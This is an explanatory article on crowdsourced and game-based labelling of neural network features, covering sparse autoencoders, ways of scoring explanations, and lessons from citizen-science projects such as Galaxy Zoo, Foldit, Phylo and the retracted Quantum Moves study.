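# Crowdsourced and game-based labelling of neural network features

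## Neural network features and the task of labelling them

In crowdsourced labelling of neural network features, members of the public describe in words what the small internal parts of an artificial neural network respond to. They may be volunteers, paid crowd workers or players of an online game. The practice belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a network between its input and its output. Researchers who have a copy of a network can read every number in it, but turning those numbers into descriptions a person can understand is much harder, and a modern network has millions of parts to describe.

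### Neurons, activations and features

A neural network is a large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit, or neuron, combines numbers from the previous layer into a single number, called its activation on the given input. A high activation means that the neuron responds strongly to that input. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so each neuron has a separate activation at every token.

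The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run a large collection of text through the network, record the neuron's activation at each token and read the passages where it peaks, called its top-activating examples. If they all mention dogs, "dogs" is a reasonable first guess. But the passages often fall into several unrelated groups, in which case the neuron is called polysemantic. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) attributes this to superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store what they have learned. A layer with a thousand neurons has a thousand axes, but it has room for far more than a thousand directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, which is a particular mix of many neurons, though the concepts then interfere slightly with one another. As a result, any single neuron contributes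 to many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations in one layer, x, and computes from it a much longer list with one number, zero or higher, for each of m features. It then rebuilds the original list from those numbers:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, fᵢ(x) is that feature's activation and b is a constant. Training adjusts the SAE to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

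‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The first term grows when the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second grows with every active feature, and λ sets its weight. This penalty leads the SAE to rebuild each x from a small number of features and leave the rest at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this method on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their largest SAE had 33,554,432 features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

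Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a single neuron, a direction across many neurons and an SAE feature alike, since each gives one number per input and a person can try to explain any of them in the same way. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, call the directions that an SAE learns "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model is thought to contain. This distinction is reasonable because an SAE may learn a direction that matches no concept, but most writers use the two words interchangeably. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found SAE features much easier to interpret than neurons, which is why most current labelling work deals with them.

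### From examples to an explanation

One feature in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE activates most strongly on passages that name the Golden Gate Bridge. These passages vary in topic and style, and include a remark about a huge park, a sentence about round-the-clock guards, a comparison of two structures by their colouring, a traveller's plan to arrive somewhere before sunset, and a line of dialogue. The researchers named the feature "Golden Gate Bridge". A short text that states what makes a feature activate is called an explanation. When it is only a word or a phrase, it is also called a label.

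When it activates more weakly, the same feature also responds to other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the label for roughly 1,000 of the feature's activations. The match was consistently high for strong activations and declined as they weakened. They offer several possible reasons. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence. The feature may respond most to central cases and a little to related ideas. The SAE may have separated the features imperfectly, or other features may interfere. The label may also be slightly wrong. The examples alone don't show which of these is true, so an annotator (anyone who writes or judges explanations) has to choose between labels. "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the strongest activations very well, while "Famous landmarks, above all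 the Golden Gate Bridge" covers more of the range but describes the strongest activations less exactly.

Oikarinen and colleagues define an explanation as an approximation, in terms a human can follow, of the function that turns an input into the feature's activation. A reader should be able to use it to predict which inputs will produce a high activation and which will not. This definition leaves out the feature's effect on the network's output, which is a separate question and can have a different answer.

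### Three jobs for an annotator

Writing an explanation is the most open-ended labelling task. The annotator reads the examples that most strongly activate the feature and describes what they have in common. Two people may describe the same thing differently, such as "dogs" and "canine pets", which makes their answers harder to compare or count.

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, perhaps the most common way to test an explanation of a feature is to show human raters inputs that activate the feature strongly and ask whether the explanation describes each one. The explanation's score is the share of those inputs on which at least half the raters say yes. This score doesn't penalise explanations that are too broad, as the same researchers show with a toy example. A neuron that responds to pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it responds to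 the dogs and the cat. Raters who see only those three pictures will give "pet" full marks, but also "animal", since all three show animals. An alternative is to take all the pictures that match an explanation and measure what share of them activate the neuron. "Animal" then scores only a half, but "dog" and "cat" get full marks along with "pet", although both are too narrow.

A better score divides the number of pictures that both match the explanation and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of the two. "Pet" then gets 3/3, "dog" 2/3, "animal" 3/6 and "cat" 1/3. This score requires more work from the raters, who also have to look at pictures that don't activate the neuron. Templeton and colleagues had the same difficulty with real features. They could check that strongly activating texts matched a label, but they had more trouble measuring how reliably a text that matches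 the label activates the feature.

An annotator can also predict activations from examples, without any words. They study some inputs that activate the feature and some that do not, then guess which of several new inputs will activate it. Researchers already hold the true activations, so a computer can mark the guess at once. Someone who guesses well has evidently picked up the pattern. They may still be unable to name it, and a researcher who wanted a description gets none. (A hybrid gives the guesser only a written explanation, so that good guesses count in the explanation's favour. When a language model does the guessing, the result is a simulation score.)

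### What researchers do with explanations

The most obvious use of labels is search. Neuronpedia, a public interpretability site that the engineer Johnny Lin created in 2023, lets visitors look up features by the meaning of their explanations. Labels also let researchers survey a whole SAE. In *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) mapped 16,384 features from one of Google's models, grouped them by similarity and found that many concern programming.

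Researchers can also intervene in a model by steering it, which means raising or lowering one feature's activation while the model is running. Hussein and colleagues show that a model's response shifts when they turn up a "cats" feature. In circuit tracing, researchers follow the chain of active features from a prompt to the answer. Without labels, the resulting diagram identifies those features only by number. McDougall and colleagues hope that SAEs will help researchers detect hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour and study jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, flattery and security flaws in code. They warned against reading much into the existence of these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying to anyone.

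Some of these uses need more accurate labels than others. A bad label wastes a minute for someone browsing for features about cats, but someone who wants to monitor a model through its "deception" feature needs to know whether that feature also responds to crime novels.

### The size of the job

Lin (2025) reported in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that Neuronpedia held over 60 million features and over 50 million explanations in March 2025. Labelling 60 million features at one minute each would take a million hours, or 500 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

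The number has grown since. In January 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported over 64 million features for Google's Gemma 3 models alone, with some of the explanations still to come. That total includes features from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Google released this collection after Lin's count, so if Neuronpedia removed nothing in between, the two figures add up to more than 120 million features, which would take over 1,000 person-years to label at one minute each. One minute is also an optimistic estimate, and it covers only one person's opinion of each feature. Collecting three opinions per feature would triple the time.

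These totals may overstate the useful work. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, about 65% of the features were "dead": they did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens, so there were no examples from which to label them. Google DeepMind (2024) said that many of the more than 30 million features in an earlier collection probably overlap. However, the work never ends, because developers keep releasing new models. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that each new SAE requires a fresh round of collecting and summarising examples.

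*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* concludes that people cannot feasibly interpret every feature by hand. Language models now write most explanations, so a public project has to add value by writing better explanations for features that matter or by checking the machine-written ones. This takes much less work than labelling every feature. If five people each spent a minute on each of 10,000 chosen features, the total would be about 830 hours.

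### Why ask the public

Crowdsourcing means getting work, ideas or content through an open call to a large group of people, usually online. The U.S. Code's *Crowdsourcing and citizen science* (2016) limits the term to voluntary contributions, but machine learning researchers also use it for paid piecework. Citizen science is voluntary public participation in scientific research, which can range from collecting data to framing the question. A game with a purpose produces useful data as a by-product of play. Neuronpedia ran one until early 2024, in which players explained neurons.

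One argument for asking the public is that enough volunteers could do all the work. A hundred thousand people could supply the million hours by working ten hours each, though few projects attract that many. Another is that the public knows about more subjects. Claude 3 Sonnet's features cover neuroscience, famous people, details of computer code and concepts that recur across languages, and no small team knows all of that.

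A feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, is an example of where such knowledge might help. The two machine-written explanations on Neuronpedia are "game" and a sentence describing the feature as a detector of the word "game". The feature is active on 0.042% of tokens, about one in 2,400. The same page lists tokens that the feature makes more likely in the model's output, including "games", the Persian word for a game and a Chinese word for play. A reader of Persian or Chinese would wonder whether the feature concerns the idea of play rather than one English word. That possibility is worth testing, but the list is only a hint, because what a feature promotes can differ from what activates it, and the list also contains "Subscribe" and "municipal".

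Congress notes in the U.S. Code that crowdsourcing projects also connect members of the public to science and to each other. This benefit can justify a project whose data are mediocre, as long as its organisers are honest about whether their aim is good data or public engagement.

The main doubt is that no list exists of what each feature really means, so an organiser would have nothing to mark the public's answers against. Current research has the same problem. Meng and colleagues trained a model to write explanations directly from SAE directions, using training material from Neuronpedia. They found Neuronpedia's explanations so uneven in reliability that they had another language model filter them first. They then scored their own system by how often it agreed with the Neuronpedia explanation. On 1,000 features sampled from across one SAE, all of which had passed the strictest filter, their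 best version agreed 56.1% of the time. Where the two disagreed, either could be wrong, and they state that agreement does not establish correctness.

The lack of an answer key causes two problems for a public project. Organisers of crowdsourced work often mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, to identify careful annotators. For feature labelling, they must first find features on which experts agree, and those are likely to be the easy ones. Organisers also rely on aggregation, which combines several people's answers to one question into a single estimate. Aggregation works well when people make different mistakes, but five annotators who read the same ten top-activating examples may all write "Golden Gate Bridge" and miss other monuments that activate the feature less strongly.

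## What crowdsourced science has achieved, and under which conditions

Scientists in other fields have also asked the public for help with questions whose correct answers weren't already known. Astronomers use a catalogue of galaxy shapes made by volunteers, although nobody has a list of every galaxy's true shape. Biologists have tried similar projects with proteins, DNA and brain cells. Some of these projects have a strong record, but their published success rates need careful reading, and the team for the game Quantum Moves had to withdraw its main claim.

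### Galaxy Zoo

Many galaxies are either spirals or smooth ellipticals, and astronomers use the shape to learn about a galaxy's past. By 2007 the Sloan Digital Sky Survey had photographed far more galaxies than astronomers could look at one by one. Most researchers sorted them by a stand-in for shape, such as colour, because spirals tend to be bluer. But sorting by colour misses red spirals. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) put images of 893,212 of the survey's objects online and asked the public to judge their shapes by eye.

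A new volunteer read a short tutorial and then classified 15 standard galaxies that the team members agreed on. Anyone who got more than 11 right could start. The team kept this bar low to attract as many people as possible. The site then showed one galaxy at a time with six buttons: elliptical, clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral, other spiral, merger, and "star or don't know". About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, or roughly 38 per galaxy.

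The team cleaned the data in two simple steps, which removed about 4% of it. They discarded everything from 36 users who had repeatedly classified the same few galaxies, and otherwise counted only each person's first vote on each galaxy. They then gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the others. A galaxy entered the "clean" catalogue if at least 80% of the weighted vote went to one answer. The weighting changed very few classifications, but it brought more galaxies up to the threshold, raising the number of clean ellipticals from 184,743 to 219,326.

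Lintott and colleagues warn that such weighting favours the majority, which can agree on a wrong answer, so they compared the results with catalogues that professionals had made by eye. One of these listed 10,868 galaxies in the clean catalogue as elliptical, and the volunteers agreed on all but ten. For spirals, the volunteers' judgement of the arms' direction matched another catalogue 99.6% of the time. In the ten cases of disagreement, the astronomer was wrong.

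These figures slightly overstate how well the volunteers did, since they cover only galaxies on which the volunteers largely agreed. Of the 48,023 galaxies that the first group of professionals had inspected, only 19,649 met the 80% threshold. The volunteers also classified 1,676 galaxies as elliptical that those professionals had left out. A third catalogue suggests that most of these have a visible disk, which makes astronomers reluctant to call a galaxy elliptical, but the tutorial had not mentioned disks. More votes would not have corrected this, because all the volunteers had read the same instructions.

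The clean catalogue covered over 300,000 galaxies, ten times more than any earlier one of its kind, and included a substantial number of red spirals. According to *The Eighth Data Release of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey* (2011), the survey added the volunteers' classifications to its official data. A follow-up, *Galaxy Zoo 2* (Willett, Lintott and colleagues, 2013), collected over 16 million classifications of finer details for 304,122 galaxies.

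### Foldit, Phylo and Eyewire

Foldit players work on proteins, which are long chains that fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. A player bends the chain with a mouse, and the game scores the result with an energy function, a formula that estimates how stable the shape is. The game can therefore score an attempt without anyone knowing the right shape. Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023) report in *Quantifying online citizen science* that by 2021 the game had 533,322 accounts, and 119,183 of them had completed at least one puzzle.

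The game score guides the search for designs, but the designs still have to be tested in the laboratory. In one Foldit project, players designed proteins from scratch and produced more than ten million models. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* reports that Foldit's developers made 146 of the top designs, and 56 of them folded into well-formed single proteins. The developers then worked out the exact structures of four, which closely matched the players' models. This is an impressive result for amateurs, but the other 90 designs failed this test, so a project that relied on the game score alone would have greatly overestimated its success.

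Foldit players have also done well against professionals. *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* describes a contest in which trained crystallographers, undergraduates, Foldit players and automatic programs fitted a protein model to experimental data. A team of Foldit players built the most accurate structure, once the organisers had excluded the disordered parts of the protein. More recently, *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reported that players had improved existing structure models. *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition* credits Foldit with showing that humans fold proteins better than computers, but this claim needs more caution because the evidence is from 2010, a decade before DeepMind's AlphaFold made automatic prediction far more accurate.

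Phylo is a game about aligning DNA. Biologists compare species by lining up their DNA so that letters with a common ancestor sit in the same column, with gaps in some rows. Exact methods can't do this for many long sequences, so programs use approximate methods, which make mistakes. In *Phylo*, Kawrykow, Roumanis and colleagues (2012) made 739 puzzles from a computer-made alignment of 44 vertebrate species, using stretches near disease-related genes that looked misaligned. Each puzzle has up to eight rows of coloured blocks, one colour for each DNA letter. The player slides the blocks sideways to match colours within columns while leaving few gaps, and must match or beat the original alignment's score to reach the next stage.

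Good and Su (2013) report in *Crowdsourcing for Bioinformatics* that more than 12,000 players completed over 254,000 puzzles in seven months and improved more than 70% of the alignments. That figure overstates the players' contribution because it includes work done by a program. For each puzzle, Kawrykow and colleagues put every player's solution back into the full alignment, had a program fit the remaining species around it, and kept the best result. When they ran the program from scratch, without any player's solution, it produced the best of four alignments for 46% of the puzzles, compared with 36% for the player-based version. For the rest, the best was either the original alignment or a version in which the program reworked part of it. Most of the gains were small.

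So players added something for roughly a third of the puzzles, though some of that may be due to the number of attempts. Player solutions led to an improvement in 77% of puzzles with at least five different solutions, compared with 53% of puzzles with one or two. A fairer test would have given the program as many different starting points as the players supplied.

The Phylo score was also a poor guide to the quality of the final alignment. Among puzzles played at least five times, only 55% showed a positive correlation between the two, which is not much better than chance. This comparison covers only solutions that had already matched the original score. A puzzle contains 24 columns and at most eight of the 44 species, so the best arrangement of that fragment may not be the best one in the full alignment.

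In the game Eyewire, players trace individual nerve cells through three-dimensional microscope images of the retina. Good and Su group Eyewire with casual games whose organisers check answers by combining several for each item. Two malaria games in this group reached expert-level accuracy on blood images by combining answers, sometimes more than 20 per image. Their organisers also tested players on images with known answers. In FlyWire, a later project, volunteers and professional biologists corrected a computer's tracing of a fruit fly's brain.

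### Quantum Moves and its retraction

Quantum Moves presented a problem from quantum computing as a matter of carrying liquid without spilling it. Physicists can hold an atom in a focused laser beam, or optical tweezer. For some kinds of quantum computer they need to fetch an atom, bring it to another place and leave it there at rest, all as fast as possible. On the screen, the atom looks like a liquid that sloshes when the player moves too abruptly. The score is the fidelity, a number from 0 to 1:

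F = |⟨ψ_target|ψ(T)⟩|²

Here ψ(T) is the atom's quantum state at the end of the allowed time T, and ψ_target is the state it should be in. A fidelity of 1 means a perfect transfer. The problem gets harder as T gets shorter, and below a certain limit a perfect transfer is impossible.

Sherson and colleagues claimed in *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games* (2015) that players succeed where purely numerical optimisation fails. They used players' movements as starting points for an algorithm that refined them, and compared the results with those of an algorithm that started from random movements. *Nature* published the study in 2016, and the press covered it widely.

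The physicist Dries Sels soon objected. *Can math beat gamers in Quantum Moves?* (Sels, 2017) showed that a simple method, which makes small random changes and keeps the improvements, finds very good solutions in a few thousand trials, while the original team's best algorithm had used about 740 million. *Algorithms Clearly Beat Gamers at Quantum Moves* (2019) confirmed his result and found that a second standard algorithm also beat every player. Some of the original team disputed this and attributed the difference to the critics' more advanced tools.

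The computer scientist Allan Grønlund settled the matter by reading the original code, which he received almost half a year after asking for it. The algorithm was supposed to adjust the tweezer's position and strength step by step, each time in the direction that raised the fidelity. Grønlund (2020), in *Explaining the poor performance of the KASS algorithm implementation*, found a wrong sign in the formula for the strength. The algorithm therefore made the strength worse at every step, until the tweezer meant to carry the atom was practically switched off. When Grønlund corrected the sign, the algorithm outperformed all the players' solutions. He also found that, contrary to the article, the team had refined the players' solutions with a different algorithm from the one it used on the random starts. The team acknowledged both findings.

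*Nature* retracted the article on 22 July 2020 at the authors' request. In their notice, which Science News quotes, they attributed the retraction to a code error that "means the quantitative results reported are not valid". The ScienceAtHome team says in *A mistake in numerical codes causes retraction of our Nature paper* that the corrected algorithm did about as well as players and computer together, while Grønlund found that it did far better than the players. Both results contradict the claim that players succeed where algorithms fail.

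The team rewrote its code for a successor, Quantum Moves 2, in which players can run an optimiser on their own devices. Jensen, Gajdacz and colleagues (2020) tested the game on three problems in *Crowdsourcing human common sense for quantum control*. The paper's claim is more modest than the original one and much better supported. Players did roughly as well as the best standard methods on a computer cluster. Using the players' attempts as starting points for the cluster was the only approach that came close to the best result on all three problems. On one problem, a standard algorithm found only the poorer of two strategies when it started from 20,734 random guesses, but it found both when it started from the players' attempts.

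Everyone in the dispute had an exact score for every solution, but there was an error on the computer's side of the comparison. A study that compares human annotators with automated labelling runs the same risk, because a badly written prompt can handicap a language model as much as a wrong sign handicapped this algorithm. Researchers who hope the humans will win are the most likely to miss such a fault.

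### Who does the work

Most people who join a crowdsourced science project do very little. In *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications* (2015), Sauermann and Franzoni analysed the first 180 days of seven projects on Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo. The projects' 100,386 users contributed 129,540 hours of work, which would have cost about $1.55 million at an undergraduate research assistant's wage of $12 an hour. On average, the busiest tenth of a project's users supplied 79% of its classifications. The 73% of users who never came back for another day made only 15% of the classifications.

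Newer figures are similar. Strasser and colleagues found that the most active tenth of Galaxy Zoo's users did 79% of the work in November 2019, while the least active half did 2.7%. They also found that during one month in 2021, Zooniverse had 20,748 active users out of 2.3 million who had ever taken part, Eyewire had 714 out of 266,635, and Foldit had 465 out of 119,183. New sign-ups to such projects had also been slowing.

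An organiser should therefore count on a small core of regulars and spend as much effort on keeping them as on publicity. Publicity increases activity for a while. Activity on Galaxy Zoo jumped after two email newsletters, and Sauermann and Franzoni saw a spike when *Time* wrote about a project that searches for planets. But even frequent users visit less and less often. Those who stay become slightly faster, apparently through practice, so a project that loses its regulars also loses its most skilled annotators.

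Changes to the task affect who stays and how well they work. *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort* (Lyons and Zhang, 2019) reports a field experiment that gave some Zooniverse volunteers clearer information about either the desired result or the work involved. Both kinds led to fewer but better contributions. *Storm Crowds* (Barbosu and Gans, 2017) studied a project that had made its tasks harder to split into small pieces. Each volunteer contributed less, but anonymous visitors completed more whole tasks and did them well. Neither result supports making tasks as easy as possible. For feature labelling, where a careless explanation can mislead the next researcher, a smaller number of better answers may be preferable.

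A small core also limits what a crowd knows. Strasser and colleagues found that 80% of the Foldit players who mention a job in their profiles work in science or IT. On Zooniverse, 59% of participants were in the United States and 25% in Europe. An AI project that attracted similar people would have plenty of annotators for features about computer code, but it might have nobody who could check whether a feature responds to the Persian word for a game. Its organisers would have to recruit such people deliberately.

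### How feature labelling compares

In Good and Su's scheme for matching crowdsourcing methods to problems, volunteers suit very large numbers of small tasks that interest the public, while difficult games such as Foldit suit problems where a formula can score each solution. Feature labelling has as many tasks as Galaxy Zoo, but annotators who write explanations have no short list of answers to choose from, as Galaxy Zoo's volunteers do, and no energy function like Foldit's to score their attempts.

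This makes free-text explanations hard to check. A computer can count 38 votes on a galaxy, but someone must decide which of 38 explanations mean the same thing before it can find a majority, apply an 80% threshold or give more weight to people who usually agree with the others. An organiser could instead show several candidate explanations and a "none of these" button, which would make the task similar to Galaxy Zoo's. However, the crowd could then only reject a bad set of candidates, without supplying a better one.

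Predicting activations is closer to Foldit, because a computer can mark every answer. A computer can also mark written explanations with a simulation score, which relies on a language model's guesses. However, Phylo's score was exact and instant but was a poor measure of the finished alignment's quality. The organiser would therefore need to check separately that explanations with high simulation scores are good.

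Participants in these projects mostly looked at pictures or moved shapes around, which people do well. To label a feature of a language model, an annotator has to read and compare passages of text, which both people and language models can do. Kawrykow and colleagues argue that a crowdsourced project is only justified if computer programs cannot do the job better. Galaxy Zoo met this standard in 2008, when the alternative was to sort galaxies by colour and similar proxies. The claims about Quantum Moves failed even though its task was spatial. Features of image networks are probably a better match for human annotators than features of language models, because annotators can judge them by looking.

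Even when machines will do most of the labelling, a crowd can supply the labels that train them. Celino, Scrocca and Chiatti (2025), in *Mutual Understanding Between People and Systems via Neurosymbolic AI and Knowledge Graphs*, describe a game in which about 1,000 players classified some 40,000 pictures related to light pollution in a couple of months. They consider such manual labelling indispensable for training an automatic classifier, but they found it hard to keep players for long. A feature-labelling project could likewise collect a few thousand careful human judgements to test or train automated labellers.

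Feature labelling suits crowdsourcing very well in this respect, because features are easy to hand out one at a time and annotators don't need to wait for each other. The only concern, which also arose with Phylo's fragments, is that an answer can be right in isolation but poor in context. "Computer code" may be a fair label for one feature, but it helps little if hundreds of features in the same SAE respond to code. Annotators may need to see a feature's closest neighbours to write a label that distinguishes it from them.

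It is harder to predict whether enough people would take part. In a Georgia Tech article about his study, Sauermann warned that people asked to help with research that seems boring or unimportant may prefer to watch television. Many people are curious about AI, but text fragments from the internet lack the beauty of galaxies. Still, a selective project would need only a modest amount of volunteer time. Labelling the 10,000 chosen features in the earlier example would take about 830 hours, and even the smallest of the seven Zooniverse projects received 1,890 hours in its first 180 days. The average user of those projects gave between half an hour and three and a half hours, depending on the project, so the job would take roughly 240 to 1,700 people. If they behaved like other volunteers, a tenth of them would do about four fifths of the work.

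## Choosing what annotators see and what they are asked

Researchers have given annotators three kinds of task: rating an existing label, writing a description, and predicting which of two new images activates a neuron more. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used image networks that are now outdated. An organiser can still learn a lot about annotators from them, because people judge examples much as they did then.

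### Rating a label

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that labels the neurons of an image network. The network applies each neuron to every part of a picture, so researchers can highlight the regions where the neuron's activation is high. The program compares these regions with the areas people had already marked as colours, materials, objects and other concepts in a large set of pictures. It labels the neuron with the concept whose marked areas best overlap the highlighted regions.

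To check their program's labels, Bau and colleagues hired raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Each rater saw 15 pictures with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of them. The neurons came from a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. An earlier study had collected human-written labels for these neurons, and the comparison used the 882 of 1,376 neurons for which raters accepted those labels. Raters found 37% of the program's labels descriptive in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. A second group of raters found between 76% and 91% of the human-written labels descriptive, depending on the layer.

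This comparison favours the human labels, because the team had kept only neurons whose human label had already passed once. Such ratings are also noisy, since the second group rejected between 9% and 24% of the labels that the first group had accepted.

Rating is quick, and the answers are easy to count, but raters can accept two labels that mean different things. For one neuron, the program's label was "crosswalk" and the human label was "horizontal lines". A rater who looks at pictures of crosswalks could reasonably say yes to both, although only "horizontal lines" predicts that the neuron will also respond to window blinds. Researchers still ask crowd workers to judge explanations, as in a 2025 Mechanical Turk study described in the section on combining answers.

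### Writing a description

The largest set of free descriptions comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a labelling program called MILAN. To train it, the researchers chose about 20,000 neurons from seven image networks and had three Mechanical Turk workers describe each one, which gave about 60,000 descriptions. For each neuron, a worker saw the 15 images that activated it most, again with the active regions highlighted, and wrote one sentence. Each description took about 30 seconds and paid 8 cents, so the whole set took roughly 500 hours of work and cost roughly $4,800 in wages.

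The workers often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the words of two texts by meaning and gives identical texts a 1. Average agreement between workers ranged from 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. Some of the disagreement was only about wording, as when three workers described one neuron as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". For another neuron, the descriptions were "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes", which lead to very different predictions about the next image. An average score doesn't separate these two kinds of disagreement.

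The instructions may be part of the reason workers listed things such as chains, poles and animals instead of giving a rule. The instructions asked them to summarise everything in the highlighted regions and said the regions might show one thing or several. An organiser who wants a rule should ask for one, for example with "What must a new image contain to belong with these?"

MILAN chooses the description d with the highest value of

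log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

Here E is the set of top-activating images, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those images with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. The second term favours specific wording over stock phrases. The formula uses no images that fail to activate the neuron, so it cannot detect when a description also fits many of those images.

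On networks left out of training, MILAN's descriptions scored between 0.31 and 0.38 against the human ones. That is higher than the workers' agreement with each other, but MILAN's descriptions may have been easier to match because they were shorter (2.7 words on average, compared with the workers' 4.5) and used a much smaller vocabulary. The higher score therefore doesn't show that MILAN described the neurons better.

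*DeViL* (2023) later reused the human descriptions to train its own program. It reported an average BERTScore of 0.382, compared with 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for a general captioning method, so the choice of program made little difference. Unlike language models, MILAN needs such a curated dataset, and *CoSy* (2024) objects that this need limits MILAN on other kinds of material.

### Choosing between two images

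*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people predict a neuron's activations. Participants saw nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. The neurons came from GoogLeNet, a 2014 image classifier.

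The team tested whether synthetic images help. A program makes these by adjusting an image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthetic examples and 92% after seeing ordinary photographs. Without examples, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, found no significant difference between the two groups. This is encouraging for a public project, although 23 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The lay participants needed very little theory. The researchers told them that the examples were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which new image would be another favourite. Accuracy rose with more examples, from 73% with a single strongly activating photograph to 91% with nine strongly and nine minimally activating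 ones.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task on Mechanical Turk with 767 neurons from nine image networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of the responses passed their quality checks. For each network, people who saw photographs were right about 80% of the time. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. Neither more parameters nor more training images made neurons easier to understand. No network did better than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs did worse.

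This result about scale may not hold today, because even the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards and most labelling work has moved from neurons to SAE features. The team published the responses so that others could build programs that predict human ratings, which a later section covers.

Their results on difficulty are more useful to an organiser today. In the main experiment, the two new images came from the extreme ends of the neuron's range. For two networks, the team kept the same examples but also tried less extreme new images, starting at the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply at this first step, and almost to chance with synthetic examples. Neurons that were easy at the extremes were not always easy further down. People had evidently learned what the strongest activations look like, but not how the neuron behaves in general.

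The harder task would be unfair if moderate activations had a different cause from extreme ones. Zimmermann and colleagues found that activations tapered off smoothly instead of forming separate peaks. This makes a different cause less likely, but a smooth curve can still combine several causes.

The format is also expensive. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take over 200,000 responses and about $25,000. That is around $3.60 per neuron, compared with 24 cents in wages for MILAN's three descriptions. Much of the difference is because each neuron needs 30 people.

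### Recall, precision and correlation

All three formats rely on top-activating examples, which cannot show that a label is too broad, as the earlier "pet" example showed. Oikarinen and colleagues prove that rating such examples measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that match the label. It does not measure precision, the share of matching inputs that activate the feature.

Correlation takes both kinds of error into account. Let a be the feature's activation on an input, and let c be 1 if the label matches that input and 0 if it doesn't. Then

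correlation = (mean of a·c − mean of a × mean of c) / (SD of a × SD of c)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, and the means run over all inputs. The result is 1 if the label predicts the activations perfectly and 0 if it doesn't help at all.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on the 100 cat images in a set of 10,000 and 0 on the rest. The set contains 1,000 images of animals, including the cats. Every top-activating example is a cat, and therefore an animal, so the labels "cat" and "animal" both pass the raters' test perfectly. They score very differently over all 10,000 images, because "animal" also applies to 900 images on which the feature is 0. The table also includes "black cat", assuming that 20 of the cats are black.

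| Label | Matching images | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| animal | 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 0.30 |
| black cat | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.45 |

For "animal", the mean of a is 0.01, the mean of c is 0.1 and the mean of a·c is 0.01, so the numerator is 0.01 − (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.009. The standard deviations are about 0.0995 and 0.3, and dividing 0.009 by their product gives about 0.30.

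The mistake would barely lower scores on the two-choice task either. Suppose an annotator believes that the feature responds to animals and has to choose between a cat and a random image that doesn't activate it. In 9,000 of 9,900 cases the other image shows no animal, so the choice is easy. In the remaining 900 they have to guess. They will be right about 95% of the time, even though the label's precision is only 10%.

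### Sanity checks for scores

Oikarinen and colleagues collected 18 such scores, most of them already in use, and devised two tests for them. Both start with a label that describes a neuron correctly. The missing labels test deletes half of the label's matches at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of matches by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. It passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, both in experiments on real networks and in calculations for ideal neurons.

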